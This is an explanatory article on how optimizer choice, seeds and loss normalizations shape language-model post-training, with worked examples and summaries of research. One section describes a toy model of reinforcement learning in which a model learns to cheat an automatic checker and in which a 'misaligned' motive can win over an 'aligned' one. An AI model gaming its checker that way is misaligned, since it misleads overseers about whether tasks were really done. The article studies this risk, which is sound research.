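# How much of post-training behavior comes from optimizer dynamics rather than the stated objective

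## What a training objective leaves undecided

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. It turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems. Developers usually state the aim in a phrase, such as "correct answers" or "responses that people prefer", and then write code that scores the model on something close to that aim. Many different models can earn the same score. Which one training produces depends on the formula that adjusts the model, the order of the data, random numbers and the starting model. Together, these influences are called optimizer dynamics.

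The size of optimizer dynamics' effect on behavior matters for AI safety because several well-known arguments predict a model's behavior from its objective alone. Those arguments assume an exact optimizer, an idealized procedure that always returns the highest-scoring model. Real training makes many small adjustments and may stop at a different model.

### How post-training works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights determine the probability of each possible next token, and so the probability of every possible response to a prompt. These probabilities make up the model's policy, which training changes by changing the weights.

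A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves the weights a short way in a direction that should lower the loss, and the update rule is the formula that turns the gradient into that move. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same, but computes the gradient on a randomly chosen batch of data.

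Most language models are trained with a more elaborate rule. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes the two most important now, Adam and Muon. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with tiny gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. Muon, which is newer, treats the gradients of a whole layer as a matrix and makes the step about the same size in each of the matrix's directions.

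Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of good responses, and the loss is low when the model gives those responses a high probability. Preference training, which *Value Drifts* (2025) describes as the usual next stage, uses human judgments about which of two responses is better. One version fits a second model, the reward model, to these judgments and then trains the language model to score well on it. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the language model close to where it started. Another version, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

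Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes one step of a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times, and an automatic checker marks each answer 1 or 0. Suppose it answers eight times and gets two right. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer an "advantage" of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The gradient step then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step.

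This is on-policy training, in which the current model generates the training data, so each update changes the data for the next one. Supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO don't have this feedback loop because their datasets are fixed.

### One loss, many solutions

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the kind it trained on. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, and a case with two weights can be worked by hand.

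Take a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct output 5, so its loss is

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)².

Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. There are infinitely many such pairs, and the loss gives no reason to choose one over another.

If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), the first gradient is (−10, −20). The gradient's components stay in the ratio 1 to 2 all the way to the line because the second input is twice the first. Gradient descent therefore moves the second weight twice as far as the first and reaches (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, this takes one step.

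Another update rule uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. Both signs are negative, so both weights increase by the same amount at every step. With a step size of 1/3, the model reaches (5/3, 5/3) after five steps, where the loss is also zero. This rule is a simplified stand-in for Adam, whose first step has almost exactly this form.

On a new input, (1, −1), the first model predicts 1 − 2 = −1 and the second predicts 0. Both models had the same data, loss and starting point, and both fit the training example perfectly.

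In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) uses the term implicit regularization for a preference like this, which comes from the training procedure without an explicit penalty in the loss. The more common name is implicit bias. In simple models like this one, theorems identify the preferred solution exactly. The preferred solution is not necessarily better than the others, and nothing in the example makes −1 a better answer than 0.

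Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the same thing happens in neural networks, with the optimizer affecting what kind of solution training finds as well as how quickly. They contrast this with convex problems, which they picture as having bowl-shaped losses where the optimizer affects only the speed. That holds only when the loss has a unique lowest point. The two-weight loss is also convex, but it is a valley with a level floor, so the update rule still decides which solution training finds.

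Underspecification also shows up in trained networks, and the easiest way to look for it is to repeat a run with a different random seed, the number that determines all the run's random choices. D'Amour and colleagues did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and predictions from health records. Models with equivalent scores on ordinary test data performed differently on stress tests, which probe particular properties such as robustness or fairness. This variation suggests that the data is not the only cause, because a fault that lay entirely in the data should appear in every model trained the same way.

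In a recent example from speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one speech language model six times and changed only the seed. On clean recordings from the same collection as the training data, the word error rates of the six runs were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error rate on the clean recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

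*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case tested. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The seed affected the size of the change, but its direction came from what all the runs had in common.

### Where a behavior can come from

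It helps to distinguish five parts of a training run. The stated objective is what the developers say they are training for. The implemented objective is the loss or reward that the code computes, including its normalizations, limits and penalties. The other three are the data, the starting model, and the optimizer, which turns all of these into a sequence of weight changes.

People often confuse the stated objective with the one that training actually maximizes. In GRPO, the stated objective is correct answers, but Bay and Yearick point out that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the method maximize something other than the average success rate. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups of answers, GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the model's chance of solving a given problem. A small gain on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time then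 counts about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain on one that it solves half the time. Dropping the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, makes the objective the average of p again.

Both formulas increase with p, so an exact optimizer with an unlimited model would maximize both by solving every problem. In ordinary training, the two formulas lead to different models when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another, or when training stops early.

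A second quirk of GRPO affects response length. The standard formula divides each response's loby the number of tokens in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, at the same advantage, a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token one gets, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. Many readers had taken the growing length of responses during such training as a sign that models were learning to reflect.

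Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and again with Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, that continued growth stopped, and wrong answers on the test problems became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Responses still lengthened somewhat under Dr. GRPO, so the divisions explain only part of the increase.

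"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" reports that five popular open-source packages for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, all divide the loss by response length, although the written PPO formula does not. The paper's guess is that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length.

Liu and colleagues call this an "optimization bias", but under the definitions above it is part of the implemented objective, because they removed it by changing the loss without changing the update rule. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise traces these distortions to GRPO's normalization and averaging choices rather than to the checker's rewards.

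Some of these choices matter much more than others. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several normalizations on a one-billion-parameter model over 80 training steps. Dr. GRPO came out ahead by 0.003 on one seed and 0.018 on the other, from a baseline accuracy of 0.526. These leads are no larger than the difference between seeds. The prompt format mattered far more. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely changed it when the prompt contained only the question, where results from the two seeds differed by a factor of seven. Because the runs were short, they are weak evidence about the effects of the normalizations over thousands of steps.

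### Three meanings of "optimizer dynamics"

Writers on this subject use the word "optimizer" for things of very different scope, and some disagreements come down to that.

In its narrowest sense, optimizer dynamics means the effect of the update rule alone. Someone who replaces Adam with SGD or Muon, and keeps the loss, the data, the starting weights and the seed, is testing this. (The step size is an awkward part of the test. A value that suits Adam may ruin SGD, so a fair comparison has to tune it separately for each rule.)

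In a wider sense, optimizer dynamics include the whole training algorithm, including how it samples data. On-policy training then has different dynamics from training on a fixed dataset, even when both use Adam. Batch size and the number of answers per problem are also part of the dynamics.

In its widest sense, "optimizer dynamics" means the whole path that training takes from a particular starting model and seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists two main effects of the seed during fine-tuning: it determines the order of the batches and the initial values of any newly added weights. In on-policy training, the seed also affects which responses the model samples, and an early lucky success can change later training.

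A result about one of these factors is easily mistaken for a result about another. The sevenfold gap between two seeds is evidence that the training path matters, but it can't be used to judge the effect of Adam. If reinforcement learning preserves a skill that supervised fine-tuning destroys, the difference may come entirely from the sampling rather than the update rule. The starting model is also the product of an earlier optimizer, so an effect of the update rule used in pretraining can appear in post-training as a property of the starting model.

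### What "how much" can mean

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, the philosopher Northcott (2006) proposes defining the strength of a cause as the outcome with that cause in place minus the outcome with a specified alternative in its place, while background conditions stay suitably constant. Under this definition, measuring how much the optimizer matters requires specifying both the alternative and the background. For example, replacing gradient descent with the sign rule, starting from (0, 0), changes the answer by 1.

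Language models should also be compared at equal training performance. Otherwise, a difference in behavior may only reflect that one run got further in training than the other. Equal performance can mean equal reward, equal loss on held-out data or equal distance from the starting model, and the conclusion may depend on which measure is used.

The optimizer's contribution to post-training behavior can't be stated as a percentage, such as 30%, because the factors interact. Here is the two-weight example again, with four starting points.

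| Starting weights | Gradient descent ends at | Its prediction for (1, −1) | Sign rule ends at | Its prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | −1 | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | (1.4, 1.8) | −0.4 | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| (4, 0) | (4.2, 0.4) | 3.8 | (13/3, 1/3) | 4 |
| (7, 0) | (6.6, −0.8) | 7.4 | (19/3, −2/3) | 7 |

All eight models have zero loss. The sign rule gives the higher prediction from the first three starting points and the lower one from the last, so even the direction of the update rule's effect depends on the starting point. Analysis of variance, the standard method for dividing variation among causes, does not help much because its result depends on the spread of starting points. It attributes about 75% of the variation in predictions to the update rule in the first two rows, but only about 2% in the first and third rows, although the rules are the same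 in both calculations.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this objection in 1974 to attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprint) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" because its result holds only for the particular mix of conditions analyzed.

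Language models show reversals like the one in the table. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each with Muon and, separately, with Adam. Each model did better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning. The Muon-pretrained model reached 0.716 with Muon and 0.739 with Adam, and the Adam-pretrained model reached 0.719 with Muon and 0.710 with Adam. Averaging over the two models would make Muon look slightly better, even though Adam did better on the Adam-pretrained model, the kind most people have.

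Which optimizer works better also depends on the amount of pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs to compare models pretrained with Muon and with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It judged the models by how well they learned a new task and how little they forgot. Muon did better when pretraining data were scarce, and AdamW did better when they were plentiful. On one set of math questions, the crossover came at 320 tokens of data per parameter for models of 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models of 600 million. Both studies measure loss, not traits such as honesty. But if the sign of the optimizer's effect on loss can flip with scale, there is little reason to expect the optimizer to account for a constant share of subtler behavior.

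Even within one set of training runs, the share of variation due to the random seed depends on what is measured. Ginjala and colleagues varied their speech model's seed and how strongly it compressed the audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups and 4.9% of the variation in the gap between age groups. With roughly twice the training data, the seed's influence shrank on most measures.

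Researchers can still make specific comparisons, each of which holds under particular conditions, but they have to decide what to vary. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who call for a science of training dynamics in *Position*, point out that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat the seed's effect as noise. That is reasonable when comparing two methods, but less reasonable when studying the one model that a company is about to release.

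### The kinds of evidence

Theorems can establish exactly which solution a training method reaches and why, but only for models simple enough to analyze. They also rely on assumptions about the starting point and step size that large-scale training rarely meets.

Controlled comparisons in real networks give the most direct evidence about causes, at least when they change only one factor. Swapping the update rule can come close to this, but replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually changes the data, the loss and the sampling all at once, and separating their effects takes further experiments.

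In some control experiments, researchers remove the objective's information by assigning rewards at random or running the training loop without a gradient. If a behavior still appears under random rewards, the information in the real reward was not needed to produce it, but the result does not show which other part of training was responsible.

A trait is any measurable property of a model's responses or internal activity, and researchers can measure how it changes at each step of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) does this for GRPO with an equation from evolutionary biology, and its estimates closely track the rise and fall of traits that the reward does not target. Such measurements can show how an unrewarded trait spreads, but testing whether a different optimizer would have prevented it requires a second run with that optimizer.

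Developers rarely train the largest models more than once. Their records of these runs come from the systems that people use, and developers can use them to document when a behavior appeared and what the training looked like at the time. Without a second run that differs in only one factor, however, they usually have to identify the cause through experiments on smaller models.

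## Theory: which solution gradient training picks

In the two-weight example, training stopped at specific weight values, where the loss reached zero. Cross-entropy, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right tokens but never quite reaches zero. Training can keep enlarging the weights forever, so theorems about such losses describe the direction in which the weights grow. The best-understood case is a simple classifier.

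### Classification and the maximum margin

Suppose a model like the one in the two-weight example, but with any number of weights, answers "yes" if its output is positive and "no" if it is negative. Let z be this output, with the sign flipped for examples whose correct answer is "no", so that a positive z means the model is right. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)).

Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gets every training example right. Doubling those weights doubles every z and lowers the loss, but it doesn't change any of the yes-or-no answers, which depend only on the direction of the weights. Usually a range of directions classifies the training data perfectly.

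Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which of these directions gradient descent approaches. For any separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows so slowly that the first term eventually dominates. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a z of at least 1. Put another way, if all weight vectors had length 1, the one pointing along ŵ would have the largest z on its worst example. That worst-case z is the margin, and ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. The loss contains no term for the margin or for the length of the weights, so the preference comes entirely from gradient descent.

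The proof depends on the shape of the loss. Once z is large, an example's contribution to the gradient is roughly e^(−z), so an example with a z of 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a z of 15. The examples with the lowest z soon supply nearly all of the gradient, and the weights grow in the direction that raises z for those examples.

Gradient descent approaches this direction slowly. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving that error means roughly squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues suggested that this slow convergence is why continuing to train a classifier can help even after it makes no mistakes on its training data.

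### How the favored solution changes with the update rule

Soudry and colleagues stressed that their result is specific to gradient descent. Other update rules lead to other margins, and the pattern is clearest when we compare how each rule measures the size of a step. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given ordinary (Euclidean) length. The sign rule from the two-weight example does the same, but measures a step by its largest change to any single weight (the max-norm).

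Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that the weights end up maximizing the margin under the same norm that measures the optimizer's step size. Sign descent maximizes the max-norm margin, and so does Adam if its step size decreases over time and a tiny constant in its formula is left out. Spectral descent, an idealized Muon without momentum, maximizes the margin under the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch an input. The theorems cover cross-entropy loss with any number of classes, while most earlier work covered only two.

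Gradient descent and sign descent can give different answers on new inputs. Take a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and the correct answer "yes", and start from weights of zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2) forever, and sign descent moves them along (1, 1). Both classify the example correctly with growing confidence. On a new input, (3, −2), weights along (1, 2) give 3 − 4 = −1, so the answer is "no", while weights along (1, 1) give 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is "yes".

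### Adam and Muon as people run them

Adam adds a small stability constant, ε, to the number it divides by to prevent division by zero. PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default. While gradients are much larger than ε, Adam behaves much like the sign rule. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink below ε, so Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and becomes ordinary gradient descent. In the limit, it therefore maximizes the Euclidean margin.

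Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long each phase lasts. If the step size falls like 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the default ε. The classifier is still close to the max-norm solution at that point. By then its weights have grown long, and the later updates are so small that turning the weights toward the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps proportional to some power of 1/ε, or of 100 million. If the step size falls like 1/t, the wait is exponential in a power of 1/ε. A theorem about the limit would predict the Euclidean solution, but anyone who stopped at a realistic time would find the max-norm one. (Depending on the data, the late change can make predictions on new examples better or worse.)

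Batch size also affects which solution Adam reaches. The max-norm result assumes that Adam uses the whole dataset at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean margin instead when it uses one example per step, even with no stability constant. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reaches the max-norm margin at any batch size.

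The step-size schedule also affects which solution training picks. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied deep linear networks, which apply several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity between them. They proved that with a constant step size and three or more layers, Adam doesn't maximize any fixed margin of the usual kind. The final direction depends on the starting weights, and for some datasets, changing only those weights can move it anywhere within a region of directions.

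This happens because Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients. The gradients shrink about as fast as old ones fade from that average, so the relative sizes of its entries settle at values set earlier in the run. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each weight, and Gronich and Vardi showed that it maximizes a Euclidean margin rescaled in the same way. Two runs with different histories therefore maximize different margins. Under these conditions, the starting point has a lasting effect on the solution, whereas its effect eventually disappears for gradient descent on a linear classifier.

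A small constant in Muon has an effect similar to that of Adam's ε. Idealized Muon makes the step exactly the same size in every direction of the gradient matrix. This takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial to it five times. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that for a linear classifier, this practical version ends at the same solution as gradient descent. When gradients are very small, the constant dominates the division and the polynomial is nearly linear, so the update is approximately a multiple of the gradient.

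Even without the constant, Muon with a fixed number of polynomial steps can reach a direction that is neither the spectral nor the Euclidean one. To recover the spectral margin, Wu and colleagues had to let the number of steps grow with the logarithm of training time.

Their main theorem requires a very small step size, though. For the logistic loss without momentum, the upper bound is 4 × 10⁻⁷ divided by both the square of the largest example's length and the most that the five polynomial steps can magnify an input, which is about 485. For examples of length 1, the bound is less than one billionth, far below the step sizes people use with Muon. The theorem is good evidence that an idealized analysis can get the limiting solution wrong, but it doesn't establish which solution Muon reaches at ordinary settings.

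### Reinforcement learning with several right answers

In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, the average reward on a problem is the total probability that the model gives to correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to prove that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward and has a gradient of zero. A model that always gives the same correct answer therefore earns the same reward as one that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand correct answers.

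Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed a rule for which of these policies training reaches. It is part of their explanation of why, in their experiments, reinforcement learning erased fewer old skills than supervised fine-tuning. They begin with a fact about filtering, their Lemma 5.1. Sample answers from a policy p, throw away the wrong ones, and call the distribution of the remaining answers q. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, q has the smallest KL divergence from p,

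KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

The lemma is true because filtering leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged, and any further change to them adds to the divergence.

Theorem 5.2 extends this to training. It states that policy gradient, which follows the gradient of the average reward, converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among all optimal policies that the model can represent. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible answers, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex family of policies (any mixture of two policies in the family is also in it) and "suitable regularity conditions". According to the appendix, these conditions are that the policies form an exponential family (a standard type of statistical model), that they give every answer some probability, and that the family contains an optimal policy. Strictly, the last two conflict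 whenever a wrong answer exists, because a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong. One therefore has to read the theorem as describing a limit that training approaches.

A problem with three possible answers is enough to test the theorem. Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answers B and C with probability 0.2 each, and that A and B are correct. The theorem's prediction is the filtered distribution, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which keeps the starting model's 3 to 1 ratio between them.

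Suppose the model has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The average reward is initially 0.8, so without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, A and B each have an advantage of 0.2 and C has an advantage of −0.8.

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. In this model, it moves each logit in proportion to the answer's advantage. A and B have the same advantage, so their logits rise by equal amounts and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1. Training ends at 0.75 and 0.25, as predicted.

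Plain policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the logits. It moves each logit in proportion to the answer's advantage times its current probability, so the first step raises A's logit by 0.12 times the step size and B's by only 0.04 times. The gap between the two logits widens at every later step.

With very small steps, a conserved quantity determines the end point. If a and b are the logits of A and B, and S is the sum of the three exponentiated logits, then a rises at the rate P(A)·P(C), where P(A) = e^a/S, so e^(−a) falls at the rate P(C)/S. By the same calculation, e^(−b) falls at that rate too, so e^(−b) − e^(−a) stays at its starting value of 1/0.2 − 1/0.6, or about 3.33. Since e^(−a) is positive, e^(−b) can never drop below 3.33, and b can never rise above about −1.2. The three logits always add up to the same total, so C's probability can only approach zero if a or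 b grows without limit. Because b is bounded, a must grow, and all of the probability ends up on A.

| Chance of a correct answer | Plain: A | Plain: B | Natural: A | Natural: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 71.7% | 18.3% | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| 99% | 90.3% | 8.7% | 74.2% | 24.8% |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 74.9% | 25.0% |
| 100% (limit) | 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% |

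Starting from the same model and using the same rewards, natural policy gradient and plain policy gradient both approach full reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy ends at 0.22 under the natural version and at 0.51 under the plain version.

### What the proof of the KL theorem covers

This three-answer model meets the theorem's assumptions in the limiting sense above, but plain policy gradient doesn't reach the solution with the smallest KL divergence. A step in Appendix A of Shenfeld et al. explains the discrepancy.

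The appendix treats training as two repeated steps. The first filters the current policy to get q, and the second replaces the policy with the closest one to q that the model can represent. Repeating these steps leads to the KL-minimal policy. In the three-answer model, one round is enough because the model can represent q exactly.

The appendix correctly proves that one policy-gradient step is a gradient step toward q, but it then treats this partial step as if it reached q. The difference would hardly matter if q stayed fixed. The first small step toward (0.75, 0.25, 0) raises A too much relative to B, but later steps toward the same target would correct the ratio. However, reinforcement learning recomputes the target from the new policy after every step, so each new target carries over the distorted ratio and the distortions add up.

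The appendix allows incomplete moves if the errors they leave have a finite sum. Plain policy gradient fails this condition in the three-answer model because the error at each step is about as large as the remaining chance of a wrong answer. That chance shrinks like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Under natural policy gradient, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially, so the errors have a finite sum and the theorem's conclusion holds.

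Theorem 5.2 is too strong as worded. It holds for the two-part procedure, and for natural policy gradient in this example, but not for every method called policy gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation. The policies a neural network can represent do not generally form an exponential family, so real training may not converge exactly to the predicted policy.

The example still supports a looser version of their idea. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset containing only answer B would end with all the probability on B, at a KL divergence of 1.61. Plain policy gradient ends much closer to the starting model, on the correct answer that was most likely to begin with. In other cases, though, it can end far from the starting model. Suppose a problem has 800 correct answers with a starting probability of about 0.001 each, and one is slightly ahead. The smallest possible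 divergence is still 0.22, while plain policy gradient would approach 6.9 if it ran forever. Real prompts usually have far more than 800 correct responses, since the same solution can be worded in many ways.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same softmax equations and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Shenfeld and colleagues. It argues that maximizing average reward inevitably concentrates probability on one outcome, and that preventing this requires a different objective. That claim is also too strong, because the collapse occurs when each answer's probability multiplies its own update, and natural policy gradient removes that factor without changing the objective. Both papers attribute to reinforcement learning in general behavior that depends on how the update measures the size of a step.

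### How small leads grow

Answer A started out more likely and ended with all the probability. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model in July 2026 to study this "rich-get-richer" effect and what it might mean for the motives a model acquires. The toy model is also a softmax policy with three actions. Geodesic proved that if two actions are tied for the highest reward and at least one other action is worse, the more likely of the two keeps increasing its lead for as long as training continues. The proof assumes very small steps and exact gradients.

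Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses, so chance can put one action ahead of another it was tied with. Geodesic started simulated runs with the two best actions exactly tied and used an update like GRPO's but without dividing by the standard deviation. Some runs ended mostly on one action and some mostly on the other, depending on which came up more often in the first few samples. The runs varied more with smaller batches and larger steps.

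Unequal rewards produce a different result. Geodesic considered a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can also cheat in a way that always passes the checker, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. Suppose the model starts by trying honestly 30% of the time, cheating 5% and failing otherwise. The average reward is 0.29, so the update to the honest logit is 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.29) = 0.153, and the update to the cheating logit is 0.05 × (1 − 0.29), or about 0.036. The honest logit grows more than four times as fast even though honest attempts earn less.

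Honesty loses its advantage as the average reward approaches 0.8, because honest attempts are then no better than average, while cheating is still 0.2 better. With exact gradients and enough steps, this model always ends up cheating. A favorable start permanently decides between equally rewarded behaviors, but it only delays the switch to a behavior that earns more. Sampling makes that delay unreliable. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that led to honest behavior over a given number of exact steps led to cheating in a fraction of the sampled runs, because those runs sampled a cheat early by chance.

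Geodesic also applied the model to motives that earn the same reward. The three options are now ways of thinking rather than actions. One usually fails the task. The other two, one "aligned" and one "misaligned", succeed equally often during training, but the misaligned one behaves differently in new situations. Since the reward depends only on success, these two compete as two equally good answers do, and the one with the larger initial share wins. Simulated runs with different initial shares had identical success rates throughout training but behaved differently in the new situations.

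Geodesic explicitly presents its toy model as an illustration of what could happen, not as proof that language models behave this way. The toy model assumes that a model's motives are separate options with fixed behavior, each with its own logit. If training instead changes what a motive leads the model to do, the calculation no longer applies. The toy model also has only one task, and Geodesic doesn't know how far the results depend on the softmax form.

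Some experimental evidence from simpler agents suggests that early learning can have lasting effects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on sequences of tasks in over 100 training pipelines and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Goals that agents learned early could persist and influence the goals they learned later. The agents also tended to generalize according to the environment's most salient features, and salience depends on the environment as well as the training history.

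### Networks that stop before the limit

Theorems about limits can be badly misleading about a run of ordinary length, even in models where every assumption holds. The earlier classifier has one training example, (1, 2), with the answer "yes". In the limit, gradient descent trains it to answer "no" on the new input (3, −2) from any starting point. With starting weights (1, 0) and a step size of 1, the training loss falls below 0.001 within about 200 steps, but the answer on (3, −2) stays "yes" for about 1.8 million steps. From (2, 0), the loss falls just as quickly, but the answer takes about 16 trillion steps to change, so in practice the starting weights decide the answer.

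Post-training is a case of this kind because it is short and starts from weights that pretraining has already made large and useful. Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs on language models made one pass through the data. They also used AdamW, which is neither plain nor natural policy gradient, so we can't use either the left-hand or the right-hand columns of the three-answer table to predict their results.

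A language model also has no separate logit for each complete response. All of its responses depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one correct answer more likely will usually change the probability of others, including answers to different prompts. The quantity conserved in the three-answer example is then no longer conserved. Similar wordings of one solution might become more likely together, whereas in the toy model they would compete. Theorems for networks with shared weights exist, but Zhao notes that a typical one covers very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, so it may explain why training converges but not what features the network learns.

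Even an exact result about margins would not be enough to predict a model's behavior, because a large max-norm margin concerns the sizes of weights. To predict whether a model flatters its users, one would also need to know which of the available solutions flatter and how large their weights are. The theorems here don't establish either.

*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures an optimizer's bias during training, rather than in the limit, by comparing runs at the same training loss. In small artificial tasks, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, which suggests that a higher rate had mainly moved the run further along. Strengthening Adam's division by past gradient sizes still changed how updates were distributed among the weights. In an image classifier, stronger division lowered the loss on most examples but could raise it on the hardest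 ones, and it changed which examples were hardest.

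## Experiments that change only the update rule

Post-training stops long before the limits that the theorems describe, so we need experiments to find out what an update rule does in a run of ordinary length. A fair experiment changes only the update rule, gives each rule a suitable step size, and compares runs that have made equal progress.

### How three rules use one gradient

A layer with two inputs and two outputs has a 2-by-2 weight matrix. A batch of data might give a gradient with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). SGD subtracts a multiple of this gradient from the weights, and Adam's first step uses only the signs of its entries. Muon replaces the gradient with the nearest matrix that stretches every input by the same factor.

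| Rule | Subtracted from top row | Subtracted from bottom row | Size of output change for input (1, 1) | Size of output change for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3, 0 | 4, 5 | 9.49 | 3.16 |
| Adam | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 0.89, −0.45 | 0.45, 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

SGD changes the layer's response to (1, 1) three times as much as its response to (1, −1). The ratio is about 2.2 under Adam and 1 under Muon. Muon also moves the top-right weight, whose gradient is zero, because it works on the matrix as a whole.

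With Adam and Muon, later steps also depend on earlier gradients. If one weight's gradient is 3 on the first step and −3 on the second, SGD moves the weight and then puts it back. Adam, with common settings for its running averages, moves it by one unit, then back by only 0.05. Muon keeps a running total of past gradients and applies its matrix operation to that total.

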